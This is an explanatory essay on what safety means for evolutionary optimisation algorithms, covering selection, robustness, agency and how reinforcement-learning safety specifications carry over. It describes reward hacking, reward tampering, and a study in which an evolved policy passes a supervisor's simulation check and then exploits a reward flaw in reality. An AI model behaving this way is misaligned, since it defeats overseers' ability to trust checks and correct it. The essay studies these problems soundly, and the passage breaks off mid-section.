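# What safety means for evolutionary optimisation algorithms

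## How evolutionary search works

An evolutionary algorithm is a search procedure that keeps a population of candidate solutions to a problem, varies them, and selects among them by measured fitness. A candidate can be anything a computer can store and alter, such as a list of numbers, a timetable, a program or a robot controller. The idea goes back to the 1950s. Three groups built working methods on it in the 1960s and developed them separately for about fifteen years. The methods came together under the name of evolutionary computing only in the early 1990s, as Eiben and Schoenauer recount in *Evolutionary Computing*. Applications include crew scheduling, university timetables, fluid mechanics and machine learning.

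AI safety is the study of how to build AI systems that do what their designers intend, and how to prevent accidents when they do not. Much of its vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent takes actions and collects reward. Some of that vocabulary fits evolutionary search badly. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, uses the example of a robot that cleans an office with an evolved controller. The robot takes actions, but the algorithm that produced its controller only generates and tests candidates. The meaning of safety for such an algorithm therefore depends on how it works.

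### One generation by hand

Evolution needs replication, variation and selection, and a computer can supply all three, as Lehman, Clune and colleagues explain in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). Replication means copying a data structure, variation means changing parts of it at random, and selection means some rule about which copies produce further copies. In engineering work the rule is nearly always a fitness function, a procedure that gives each candidate a score. For a legged robot, the score might be the distance it walks before it falls over. An evaluation is one run or test of one candidate to obtain its score. The evaluator is everything that goes into producing the number: code, simulator, sensors, sometimes a human judge. (Some artificial-life systems have no explicit fitness function. Digital organisms in them compete for memory or processor time, and the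 ones that manage to copy themselves persist.)

Finding the whole number x from 0 to 31 with the largest square is a problem small enough to work through with pencil and paper. The answer is obviously 31, so the workings are easy to follow. TJHSST's *Sample Trace of the Genetic Algorithm*, a handout from a high school in Virginia, credits the example to Goldberg, who wrote an early textbook on genetic algorithms. Each candidate is a string of five bits read as a binary number, so 01101 stands for 13. Coin tosses determine the first four strings, and the fitness function squares the number each string stands for.

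| Candidate | x | Fitness (x²) | Share of total | Expected copies | Copies drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01101 | 13 | 169 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 11000 | 24 | 576 | 0.49 | 1.97 | 2 |
| 01000 | 8 | 64 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 10011 | 19 | 361 | 0.31 | 1.23 | 1 |

Selection works like a roulette wheel on which each candidate's slot is proportional in width to its fitness. Four spins pick four parents. In the handout's example, the wheel lands on 11000 twice and never lands on 01000, which had about a one in five chance of being picked at least once.

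Recombination, or crossover, cuts two parents at the same point and swaps their tails. TJHSST's *Worksheet on a Simulation of a Genetic Algorithm* cuts 01101 and 11000 after the fourth bit, which gives 01100 and 11001. It cuts the other pair, 11000 and 10011, after the second bit, which gives 11011 and 10000. In decimal, the children are 12, 25, 27 and 16. Average fitness rises from 292.5 to 438.5 and the best score from 576 to 729, but two of the four children score lower than both their parents.

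Mutation then flips each bit with some small probability. If it flips the third bit of 11011, the result is 11111, which is 31.

Each generation ends with replacement. In the simplest scheme, the children replace all the parents, even the good ones. An elitist scheme keeps the best candidate, so the best score never falls. The loop repeats until the search uses up its evaluation budget or stops improving. The returned solution is usually the best candidate found, and it is a tiny fraction of what the search has tried. A population of 100 over 200 generations means up to 20,000 evaluations, many of them on candidates worse than their parents.

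The procedure needed only the scores and never used the fact that squares grow with x. Eiben and Schoenauer write that in many applications the fitness function is the only information about the problem that the algorithm contains, and that computing it takes 99% of the effort in most real-world cases.

Roulette selection can let one very fit candidate quickly fill the population, so tournament selection, which draws a few candidates at random and keeps the best, has become more common in practice. A population clustered in one small region takes as much work to evaluate as a varied one, but it has lost the benefit of containing different candidates. Some methods, such as novelty search and MAP-Elites, therefore build diversity into selection.

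### Four families of algorithm

Genetic algorithms work much as in the example. They typically evolve strings of bits, getting most of their variation from crossover and less from mutation. People also use the name for algorithms that apply the same loop to other representations.

Evolution strategies evolve vectors of real numbers, such as a controller's settings, and vary them by adding Gaussian noise. Many versions adjust the size of the noise during the search, and the best known, CMA-ES, also adapts how changes in different parameters are correlated.

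Genetic programming evolves programs or formulas. It stores them as trees, so crossover can swap a branch of one program for a branch of another. A typical product is a formula that scores credit applicants.

*Neuroevolution in Games* (Risi and Togelius, 2014) defines neuroevolution as generating artificial neural networks with evolutionary algorithms, which can evolve the connection weights, the wiring or both. Neuroevolution is named for what it produces rather than the procedure it uses, so it overlaps with the other three. Many evolved robot controllers are neural networks produced this way.

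One modern variant departs from the picture of survivors and offspring. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, keep a single parameter vector θ and surround it with n randomly perturbed copies. The update is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + α · (1/nσ) · Σ Fᵢεᵢ

where εᵢ is the i-th random perturbation, σ the size of the noise, Fᵢ the score of the i-th copy and α the length of the step. The algorithm scores each copy, discards it, and moves θ towards the perturbations that did well. The vector that comes out at the end may therefore be one that the search never evaluated, unless someone tests it separately.

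This method taught a simulated humanoid to walk in under ten minutes using 1,440 parallel workers. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, later applied it to language models, adjusting all the parameters of models with up to 8 billion parameters using only 30 perturbed copies per generation. On an arithmetic puzzle, they raised one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 31.2% to 66.8%, compared with 55.1% for the best reinforcement-learning run. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) applies the same method to a score that depends on how a model's answer relates to its "meta answer", a separate output. Such a score is awkward to use when training on individual examples, but this method can use it easily because it needs only one number per candidate.

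### One score for a whole evaluation

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. Its policy is the rule that assigns actions to states. The usual formal model is the Markov decision process, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists the model's parts as the states, the actions, a transition function that gives those probabilities, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The agent's task is to find a policy that maximises the expected total discounted reward.

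"Reinforcement learning" names a kind of problem as well as a set of methods, and an evolutionary algorithm can work on the same problem by treating each policy as a candidate. *Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (Moriarty, Schultz and Grefenstette, 2011) illustrates the difference in feedback with a board of 25 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner, moves only right or down, and collects the number on each square it visits until it leaves the board. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, estimates the value of each action in each state. For the second square of the second row, its final estimates are 15 for moving right and 8 for moving down, because the square below carries a penalty of 5. An evolutionary algorithm gets only one number for the entire policy, such as 17 for a policy that follows the best route. Bad moves disappear from the population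 only because policies that contain them tend to leave fewer offspring.

On the same board, a route that steps onto the penalty square but otherwise follows the best path totals 10, while one policy in their sample population avoids every negative square and totals 9. Selection on the total favours the first. A Q-learner maximising the same total would favour it too, but its table would show which move lost the points, whereas the evolutionary algorithm has only the two totals. Abrantes and Abrantes (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, object that current evolutionary algorithms discard the record of states and actions that a candidate leaves behind, and so lose some of their potential efficiency.

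The coarse score has advantages. Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of individual actions and have to estimate which way to adjust them. Salimans and colleagues show that the variance of the simplest such estimate grows almost linearly with the number of steps in an episode. The corresponding term for evolution strategies does not depend on the number of steps. Moriarty and colleagues built a small task in which two different situations give the agent identical sensor readings. Q-learning averaged over the two and settled on a policy with an expected reward of 1.0. The evolutionary algorithm consistently brought 80% of its population to the best policy available, which has an expected reward of 1.875.

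Evolutionary search is worse at retaining what it has learned, though. The population keeps no record of bad decisions, and mutation can gradually erase the right response to a rare situation, because candidates seldom meet that situation during evaluation and lose no fitness by getting it wrong. A cleaning robot could well lose the right response to a person lying on the floor this way.

Some evolutionary methods do use finer feedback. Learning classifier systems evolve individual if-then rules and pass credit back from one rule to the next. *Bridging Evolutionary Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) surveys the many hybrids of the two approaches. *The Time Value of Evolution* (2026) treats the search itself as a Markov decision process. The state summarises the current candidate and its test results, the action instructs a language model to refine, interpolate or explore, and the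 reward at each of eight steps is the rise in the best fitness so far. Each candidate still gets a single score, but a reinforcement learner guides the search.

### Where damage becomes possible

Whether a bad candidate can break anything depends on where it is evaluated. Lehman describes three arrangements: evolving in simulation, transferring the result to the real world, and evolving in the real world from the start.

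In simulation, a controller that drives the robot through a window wastes only some computing time. Simulated environments in evolutionary robotics often contain just a few walls and the objects needed for the task, so the robot has nothing of value to damage even within the simulation.

Controllers that do well in simulation often do worse on the physical machine, a discrepancy that roboticists call the reality gap. *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots* (2015) notes that the gap arises partly because the search tends to exploit features that exist only in the simulator. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) reports a four-legged robot that covered 1.29 metres in ten seconds in simulation but 0.41 metres in reality with the same controller. Falling short on distance is mostly harmless, but a robot may also meet a dangerous situation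 that the simulation left out. Deployment can also make products without a body harmful. A credit-scoring formula harms nobody while the search fits it to old records, but it can harm borrowers once a bank relies on it.

Search and transfer can overlap. Some researchers run the last part of the search on hardware, and the "transferability approach" tests a few candidates on the physical robot during the search to learn where the simulator can be trusted. Both methods bring back some risk during evaluation, because a small mutation of a good walking gait may make the robot fall.

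When the whole search takes place in the real world, every candidate has to be tested physically. *Evolved embodied phase coordination enables robust quadruped robot locomotion* (2019) lists the practical limits: there is too little time for many evaluations, the hardware wears out, and the robot can break while trying poor movements. Moriarty and colleagues thought it very likely that an evolutionary algorithm would generate at least some very bad policies, and added that reinforcement-learning methods also explore undesirable states. A search entirely in the real world is still possible, and *Real World Morphological Evolution is Feasible* (2020) used only experiments with a physical robot.

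Lehman calls any evolution in the world "embodied evolution". Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto (2017), in *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics*, reserve the term for groups of two or more robots that each run their own copy of the algorithm and exchange controllers when they meet. No central authority selects the parents, and the controllers keep changing after deployment. The search never has to finish, so it need not return a solution.

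### Five things that could be safe

Suppose a firm evolves the controller of an office-cleaning robot and says it did so safely. "Safely" could describe any of the following.

- The returned solution. The firm installs one controller, and that controller cleans the office without knocking over a vase or running into anyone.
- Each evaluation. The firm tried thousands of other controllers first. If it tried them on a real robot in a real office, none of those broke a vase or hurt anyone either.
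- The fitness function. A score that counts messes cleaned can reward a robot for making new messes and cleaning them up, an example that Lehman takes over from earlier work on AI safety. A safe score would be one that ranks such a robot below one that simply cleans the office.
- The search as a process. Several robots may go on evolving in the building at night and passing controllers to one another. The concern is then whether anyone can watch, limit and stop this, and what it will have produced after some months, whichever controller happens to be running today.
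- An agent that the search produces. The controller may itself be able to learn. Moved to an unfamiliar office, it explores the rooms to find out how to clean them, and it may do damage there through behaviour that it acquired after the evolutionary search had ended.

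## What evolutionary search optimises when nothing in it has a goal

An evolutionary search often returns the candidate with the highest fitness score, or one close to it. But which candidates leave offspring also depends on the size of the mutations, how the algorithm turns scores into copies, and luck. Together, these influences can make the search consistently favour traits the designer never specified.

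### The average score of a cloud of candidates

The preference is easiest to derive for the evolution strategy described earlier, which keeps one parameter vector θ and scores perturbed copies of it. Write f(x) for the fitness of a candidate x, and p_θ for the distribution from which the algorithm draws its candidates. The algorithm climbs

J(θ) = E[f(x)], with x drawn from p_θ

which is the average score of the copies. The score of θ itself, f(θ), appears nowhere in it.

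To climb J, the algorithm needs its slope. Written out, J(θ) = ∫ f(x) p_θ(x) dx, and θ enters only through p_θ. Because ∇p_θ = p_θ ∇log p_θ, the slope is

∇J(θ) = E[f(x) ∇log p_θ(x)]

a step that *Natural Evolution Strategies* (2011) calls the log-likelihood trick. With Gaussian noise of size σ, each candidate is x = θ + σε, and ∇log p_θ(x) comes to ε/σ. Averaging over n samples gives (1/nσ) Σ Fᵢεᵢ, the direction of the update in the previous section. Nothing here differentiates f, and J has a slope even where f jumps, as *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) points out.

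If f is smooth and σ is small, J(θ) is approximately f(θ) plus σ²/2 times the sum of the second derivatives of f at θ. At a peak those derivatives are negative, so J lies below f, and the gap is larger for sharper peaks.

Suppose each candidate is a single number and the landscape has two peaks, far apart. Candidates within 0.1 of the first peak's centre score 10, those within 2 of the second peak's centre score 6, and all others score 0.

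| Step size σ | Average score centred on the narrow peak | Average score centred on the wide peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 5.73 |
| 0.12 | about 6 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 9.5 | 6 |

At σ = 1, only about 8% of the narrow peak's copies land within 0.1 of its centre, whereas about 95% of the wide peak's copies land within 2 of its centre, so selection favours the wide peak. At σ = 0.05, about 95% of the narrow peak's copies also land within 0.1 of its centre, and selection favours the narrow peak because it is higher, even though the fitness function is the same.

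The effect grows with the number of parameters. If a candidate has eleven parameters and each must lie within the stated distance, the narrow peak averages 10 × 0.9545¹¹ ≈ 5.99 at σ = 0.05. This is just under the wide peak's 6, and neural networks have far more than eleven parameters.

Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, first looked for this behaviour on small artificial landscapes. One was a hill whose summit they had cut down to zero fitness, leaving a ring around a hole. At σ = 0.16, θ settled in the middle of the hole because many of the copies landed on the ring. At σ = 0.002, it stopped at the edge of the hole, much as ordinary gradient following did. Someone who used θ from the first run would get a candidate that scores zero, even though the copies scored well on average.

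The researchers then tested a simulated humanoid controlled by a network of about 167,000 weights. They took networks that scored about 6,000 from an evolution strategy, a genetic algorithm and TRPO, a policy-gradient method. They perturbed each network 1,000 times and divided the median perturbed score by the original one. Across ten networks per method, the evolution strategy's networks were significantly more robust than the others. The main test slightly favoured them because it used the noise they had trained with. But the genetic algorithm's networks did worse even under their own training noise, which was about nine times smaller. TRPO's networks were also more robust than the genetic algorithm's, although TRPO never perturbs weights, and the paper does not explain why.

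All of this assumes a fixed σ. If the algorithm adapts σ to the scores, as *Integer Natural Evolution Strategies* (2026) describes, a search that has found the narrow peak can shrink σ until nearly every copy lands on it, and the pull towards robustness fades.

The robustness is also of a limited kind. *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012) distinguishes mutational robustness, keeping a function when the genotype changes, from environmental robustness, keeping it when the surroundings change. The two are closely related in organisms. Lehman and colleagues speculated that they might also go together in evolved networks, but did not test this. Environmental robustness matters much more for an office-cleaning robot, because people will move the furniture after it is installed but are unlikely to alter its weights at random.

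Qiu and colleagues say one advantage of evolution strategies for language models is that they are less susceptible to reward hacking, in which a model scores highly without doing the intended task. One possible reason, as with the two peaks, is that averaging works against an exploit that needs precise parameter settings, because it is a narrow peak. Averaging would still favour an exploit that works across a broad range of settings, which is a wide peak.

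### Survival of the flattest

Populations that have no central θ show the same effect. *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001) reports an experiment with programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. The experimenters evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors. The two differed only in mutation rate, which was four times higher in one than in the other. In 12 pairs, the dominant program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. When the experimenters made the programs in those 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates, the slower copier won in every pair once the rate was high enough.

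The slower programs were on lower but flatter fitness peaks, so more of their mutated offspring still worked. In Caltech's account of the work, Wilke, one of the experimenters, describes this as trading replication speed for robustness against mutations.

*Mathematical description of continuous time and space replicator-mutator equations* (2024) shows that when fitness falls off quadratically from a peak, a population there grows at the rate K − m/w, where K is the height of the peak, w its width and m the strength of mutation. With the heights and widths of the two-peak example, mutation of strength 1 gives growth rates of 0 for the narrow peak and 5.5 for the wide one. At strength 0.05, the narrow peak has the higher rate, 9.5 against just under 6. This reversal has the same cause as the earlier one, though the figures are close to the earlier ones partly by luck, because the peaks have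 a different shape here. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) derives a similar penalty for narrow Gaussian peaks.

Elitism weakens the effect. If an elitist genetic algorithm finds the narrow peak, it keeps that candidate and can return it at the end, however badly its offspring do. A designer who wants solutions that tolerate mutation may therefore lose them by adding elitism, even though it looks harmless.

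### Ranks, luck and surplus code

Many algorithms discard the size of the scores before they select. Tournament selection depends only on which score is higher. Some evolution strategies replace scores with ranks, while others, including the one Qiu and colleagues used, rescale them by the population's mean and spread, as *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) notes. Ranking tends to improve performance because it reduces the influence of outliers, according to *Quality Evolvability ES* (2021).

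The outlier may be what matters for safety. Suppose that controller A scores 10 in 99 evaluations out of 100 and −10,000 in the remaining one, when it injures somebody. Controller B always scores 9. A's true average is about −90, so B is better on average. But a tournament that evaluates each controller once will pick A 99 times out of 100, and raising the penalty to a million wouldn't change that. Even a tournament that averaged 100 evaluations of each controller would reject A only about 63% of the time, because in the other comparisons the accident never happens.

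Chance also changes a population independently of fitness, which biologists call drift. In a population of 100 where 99 candidates score 1.0 and one scores 1.1, a round of roulette selection without elitism leaves the best candidate with no copies about 33% of the time, compared with 37% for each of the others. When all scores are equal and there are no new mutations, one variant eventually takes over the whole population by chance, and each variant's probability of doing so equals its initial share.

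Many genotypes have the same fitness and are linked to one another by mutation, and biologists call such a set a neutral space. *Software Mutational Robustness* explains that a population drifting through a neutral space gains access to new traits at the space's border, so drift does more than add noise. Two candidates in the same space may also behave quite differently in ways that the evaluator never measures. Drift could therefore lead the cleaning robot described earlier to stop braking for a person on the floor.

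In genetic programming, programs often grow much faster than their scores improve, which practitioners call bloat. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and probably more than one is right. The first is again robustness to variation. If a program has five instructions that all do useful work, a random change to one instruction always hits working code. If it also has fifteen instructions that do nothing, such as adding zero, the same change hits working code only a quarter of the time, so more of its offspring keep its score, even though the score itself is no higher. Another explanation is that long programs with a given behaviour far outnumber short ones, so random variation produces them more often.

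Designers usually cap the length of programs or penalise longer ones, which builds a preference for brevity into the rules of the search or the fitness function. Without such a measure, a lender that evolves a credit-scoring formula may get one that predicts well but that nobody can read.

### When other candidates set the score

So far the fitness function has stayed fixed. In coevolution, a candidate's score depends on the other evolving candidates it meets. Game-playing programs that evolve by playing one another are the usual example. A firm might also evolve its cleaning controllers against a second population, made up of room layouts that score points whenever a controller fails in them.

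In rock-paper-scissors, a candidate's score depends on the rest of the population. Suppose each candidate always makes the same move, and a win counts 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Against a population of 80 rocks, 10 papers and 10 scissors, paper averages 0.7 and scissors −0.7, so selection multiplies paper. Once the population contains 10 rocks, 80 papers and 10 scissors, scissors averages 0.7, even though the scissors candidate has not changed. Selection can cycle through the three moves indefinitely, with some candidate scoring well in every generation but no progress.

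The score of a candidate x is now f(x, P), where P is the current population of opponents. Selection keeps changing P, so scores from different generations no longer measure the same thing. Elitism also no longer guarantees that the best score never falls, because a champion that survives unchanged can drop from first place to last. A steady average score may mean that both sides are improving or that neither is.

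Researchers often store old opponents and test new candidates against them. This gives a fixed standard for comparison, but it covers only opponents that have already appeared. A controller that copes with every room layout in generation 50 may fail on the layouts in generation 80, and a safety test from generation 50 would not reveal that.

### Is the search an agent?

An evolutionary search can consistently favour some kinds of solution even though nobody programmed it to. Whether this means the search wants something depends on what counts as an agent. A plain genetic algorithm with a fixed fitness function is a good test case.

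Demski's *Selection vs Control* divides optimisation into two clusters. A selection process constructs options, gets feedback on how good each one is, and eventually outputs a choice. A control process, such as the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, takes only one path through the world, and every decision along the way counts. The genetic algorithm in simulation belongs in the selection cluster. It can try thousands of bad controllers and lose only computing time, and trying one controller does not change how good the others are.

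The same code looks more like control in other settings. In coevolution, earlier choices change how good later options are. On a physical robot, each evaluation has real consequences. Demski likewise classes the multi-armed bandit, a repeated choice among slot machines with unknown payouts, as a control problem because the gambler actually receives every good or bad outcome along the way.

Any efficient search also involves some control, because each choice of which candidate to evaluate next uses up part of a limited budget. Estimation-of-distribution algorithms, which are relatives of the genetic algorithm, use a model of the fitness landscape to make that choice. A plain genetic algorithm chooses very crudely, by copying high scorers and altering them at random. Demski calls the division rough and admits to remaining somewhat confused about it, so arguments should not rely much on borderline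 cases.

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) defines optimisation in terms of whole physical systems. An optimising system tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations to a much smaller set of target configurations, and continues to do so when something disturbs it. His first example is a program that computes the square root of two by gradient descent. If someone overwrites its current estimate in the middle of a run, it still arrives at the right answer.

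A computer running the search for the largest square also qualifies as an optimising system. With mutation and enough time, the population will reach 11111 from any four starting strings, even if a few are overwritten halfway through. Without mutation, it can reach 11111 from fewer starting populations, because crossover alone can never produce a final 1 if every string ends in 0. The search is also easy to redirect, since replacing x² with (31 − x)² changes its target to 00000. Searches without a fitness objective, such as novelty search, are harder to classify because they have no obvious target.

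A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also meets Flint's definition of an optimising system, and so does a growing tree. Flint deliberately leaves intention out of the definition and treats goal-directed agents as a smaller class within optimising systems. Meeting the definition therefore shows that the genetic algorithm pushes reliably towards a certain kind of result, which is reason enough to care about its safety, but it doesn't settle whether the algorithm is an agent.

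The best case for calling the search goal-directed comes from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets prices is an agent because it would set different prices if it learned that its customers had changed, whereas a rock blocking a pipe would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

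Their method turns this into an experiment. It separates ordinary variables, such as where a mouse goes, from the mechanisms behind them, such as how slippery the floor is. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and checks which others respond. A variable counts as a decision if its mechanism adapts because of the variable's later effects, and stops adapting once those effects are cut off. A variable counts as a utility if decisions respond to it even when nothing further depends on it.

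If we swap the wires to an office robot's left and right motors and rerun the search for its controller, the search returns one that suits the new wiring. Changing the fitness function also changes the result. If we disconnect the motors, so that no controller affects the score, the result no longer depends on what the fitness function rewards. By these criteria, the choice of controller is a decision and the score is its utility. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent but generally not the policy it produces, because a frozen policy does not adapt.

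Several things weaken the case. The proof that Kenton and colleagues' method correctly identifies agents assumes that an agent always makes the best available choice and never switches between equally good choices for no reason. A genetic algorithm can miss the best candidate, and drift constantly switches between equally good ones. The two-peak search with σ = 1 stops at 6 when 10 is available. Using J as the utility instead of f would fix this, but the supposed goal would then include the size of the mutations, which looks more like part of the mechanism than something to aim at. Whether the method finds an agent also depends on the choice of variables, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. If the model leaves out the utility, the method will label the utility's causes as utilities.

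The test is more informative about particular effects. Suppose some controllers break a window during evaluation, but broken windows don't affect the score. More fragile glass would lead to more broken windows without changing which controllers the search tries next. On this account, the search is trying neither to break windows nor to spare them.

It seems fair to call a run of a genetic algorithm goal-directed in a thin sense, in that what it returns depends systematically on what scores well. Little supports anything stronger. The algorithm has no model of the office and no expectations about what an evaluation will do there. Among the definitions that Kenton and colleagues review is one by Ngo that requires self-awareness and planning, and a plain genetic algorithm has neither. (A candidate that it produces may be able to learn or plan, and could then be an agent even though the search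 is not.)

### Harm without a motive

Some definitions of unsafe behaviour refer to what a system intends or has an incentive to do, such as manipulating its users or gaining control of its own reward. These definitions are hard to apply to a plain genetic algorithm because it is unclear whose intentions or incentives they would refer to. The algorithm intends nothing, the controller it returns may be a fixed table of responses, and the designer's intentions are presumably good.

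Incentives can be hard to identify even when an agent is present. Kenton and colleagues re-examine a content recommender that earlier researchers had judged safe. It maximised clicks predicted by a model of the user, so it appeared to have no incentive to change the user's opinions. But if the designers fitted that model to past clicks, a change in how people respond to recommendations would change the model, and therefore the recommender's policy. The recommender would then be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way. The original diagram doesn't specify whether the model was fitted this way, so it doesn't establish that the recommender is safe.

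An engineer can partly translate the question of whether the search has an incentive to produce window-breaking robots by asking whether controllers that break windows score higher, or leave more working offspring, than controllers that do not. Running both kinds through the evaluator and comparing their descendants would answer this. It is important to compare offspring as well as scores because mutational robustness and bloat can spread a trait that adds nothing to the score.

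Even asking what selection favoured misses some harm. A robot that lost its braking response through drift gained no advantage from losing it, so neither motive nor selection pressure explains the injury that follows. A definition based on the outcome still applies. "The robot injured someone" means the same thing whether the controller came from a genetic algorithm, a reinforcement learner or an engineer, and it also applies to a controller that the search tried once and discarded.

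## Which safety specifications for reinforcement learning carry over

Lehman took five safety problems that Amodei and colleagues had listed for machine learning in 2016 and asked how each would arise if evolution had produced the controller of an office-cleaning robot. All five arise, though often in a changed form.

| Problem | What it means for the cleaning robot | What changes under evolution, according to Lehman |
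|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The robot reaches its destination but breaks a vase on the way, and the fitness function counts only the arrival | Simulated worlds are usually too bare to contain a vase, so the problem stays hidden until the robot leaves them |
| Reward hacking | The robot scores well without cleaning the office | Practitioners know the problem well and patch the fitness function by trial and error, which is cheap in simulation but not on a real robot |
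| Scalable oversight | A thorough inspection of the carpet costs too much to repeat for every candidate | Each candidate gets one score for its whole run, so methods that reveal the reward for only some of an agent's steps may not translate easily |
| Safe exploration | The search has to find good controllers without trying disastrous ones | A mutation of a safe controller need not be safe, and a controller that learns during its own lifetime explores as well |
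| Distributional shift | The robot meets situations that it never met in training | Researchers often test controllers only in the situations they evolved in, though evolution can also continue as conditions change |

A safety problem can carry over to evolutionary algorithms even if its solutions do not. Lehman leaves open whether evolutionary methods raise different safety concerns from the rest of machine learning. They might do so because they do not formally follow a gradient, or because some of them diverge instead of optimising an explicit objective. Until this is settled, he writes, it is unclear whether the long-term safety agendas popular in machine learning apply to AI produced by artificial life or open-ended evolution. The agendas he cites include training a model of human preferences and having AI systems debate each other.

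One way to tell whether a specification carries over is to check what it refers to, such as an action, a policy or a learning rule. If an evolutionary search has no such thing, the specification cannot apply to it.

### Limits on cost and penalties for damage

Reinforcement learning usually expresses a safety requirement as a constrained Markov decision process. This adds to the ordinary model a cost function c(s, a), which might be 1 whenever the robot hits something and 0 otherwise, and a limit d. A policy π is acceptable if

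E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

where the average runs over the episodes that π produces and γ is the discount factor. The task is to find the acceptable policy with the highest expected reward. Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli (2022), in *Exploring Safer Behaviors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the general version, with several costs and a limit for each.

This definition applies to a search that evolves controllers. The evaluator can add up costs during a run just as it adds up rewards, and the inequality doesn't depend on whether π came from a policy gradient or from mutation. A search that evolves timetables has no states or steps, so the definition reduces to an ordinary constraint c(x) ≤ d on the finished timetable.

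However, the limit applies to one policy at a time. If it allows one collision per 100 episodes, and every candidate in a search of 20,000 one-episode evaluations exactly meets it, the search would still cause 200 collisions on average. A firm that runs the search on a real robot therefore needs a separate limit on total collisions. Reinforcement learning on real hardware has a similar problem, and Marchesini and colleagues add that constrained algorithms often exceed their limits anyway.

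A penalty for side effects subtracts from the reward a measure of how much the robot has changed its surroundings relative to some baseline. The robot therefore loses points for breaking a vase even if the designer never mentioned vases. Lehman thinks such penalties could be adapted for evolution. They work well with a score for the whole run, because the evaluator only has to compare the surroundings before and after.

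The baseline is hard to choose on a physical robot, though. If candidate 12 breaks the vase and nobody replaces it, candidates 13 to 20,000 start with a broken vase and receive no penalty for it. Comparing them with the room as it was before the search would instead penalise them all for candidate 12's accident. Someone therefore has to restore the room between evaluations.

Lehman also mentions algorithms that aim only for a good enough score, on the theory that side effects often come from extreme optimisation. An evolutionary search can do this by stopping once a candidate reaches that score, although that candidate may still cause side effects, such as breaking vases.

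### Blocking an action

Some safety measures override a policy's dangerous actions without changing the policy itself. For example, a filter can replace "drive forward" with "stop" whenever a robot is near stairs. Because the filter acts only on the actions a controller picks, it works the same way on an evolved controller as on any other. When used during evolution, the filter also affects later generations of controllers.

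Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, add to the Markov decision process a function that gives the probability of each executed action, given the policy and the state. They work out which policies different algorithms converge to. Q-learning in effect ignores the filter. If it picks "forward" and the filter substitutes "stop", it observes that the robot stopped and updates its estimate for stopping, not for going forward. As long as the robot still tries every action in every state, Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best without a filter.

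An evolution strategy receives only one score for the whole run, so any drop in score caused by the filter counts against the whole policy. It therefore searches for the policy that scores best with the filter in place. Such a policy may rely on the filter, for instance by approaching the stairs at full speed because the filter always brakes, and then fall once the firm removes the filter. The policy may also learn to bypass the filter.

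Langlois and Everitt built a small environment in which the second of these can happen. An agent chooses whether to act in simulation or in reality. In either place, it can complete a task or exploit a flaw in the reward function. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality, and aborting earns -3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy does in simulation and forces it to abort if the policy exploits the flaw there. One time in ten, the agent ends up in the place it did not choose.

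| | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended behaviour | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but has to abort | −2.6 |
| Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but has to abort | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

The expected rewards follow from the rules of the environment. Each algorithm's 100 runs all produced the same policy. The evolution strategy, a version of CMA-ES, needed orders of magnitude more training data than the others but found the policy with the highest reward. That policy passes the supervisor's check and then exploits the flaw where doing so yields the most reward.

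Langlois and Everitt call this a kind of "treacherous turn", in which an agent intentionally does worse in some situations to fool its supervisor. It is hard to find an intention here, because the policy is a table of action probabilities for three states and the search used only total rewards. Policies that completed the task in simulation and exploited the flaw in reality scored 2.7, more than any others. Langlois and Everitt suggest that Q-learning's failure is arguably preferable, because it makes the flaw in the reward function obvious to the supervisor.

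### Tampering without a goal

An agent may also interfere with the process that produces its reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call this reward tampering. The agent can change the reward function itself, including the feedback that trains it, or the information that the function receives. For example, a robot tampers if it covers its dirt sensor or edits the file that holds its score. They distinguish tampering from gaming a badly written reward function. A robot that makes messes in order to clean them up is gaming its fitness function.

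Everitt and colleagues want to design agents for which tampering is not an instrumental goal. They say an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can do so and the event would increase its observed reward. To find such events, they diagram what influences what and trace the paths from actions to rewards.

The running example is a grid in which the agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. The reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. The user corrects it if the agent passes by, but the agent can also step on tiles that change which objects earn reward. An agent that maximises observed reward makes both rocks and diamonds earn reward, then pushes both into the goal area.

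Everitt and colleagues describe several ways to avoid this:

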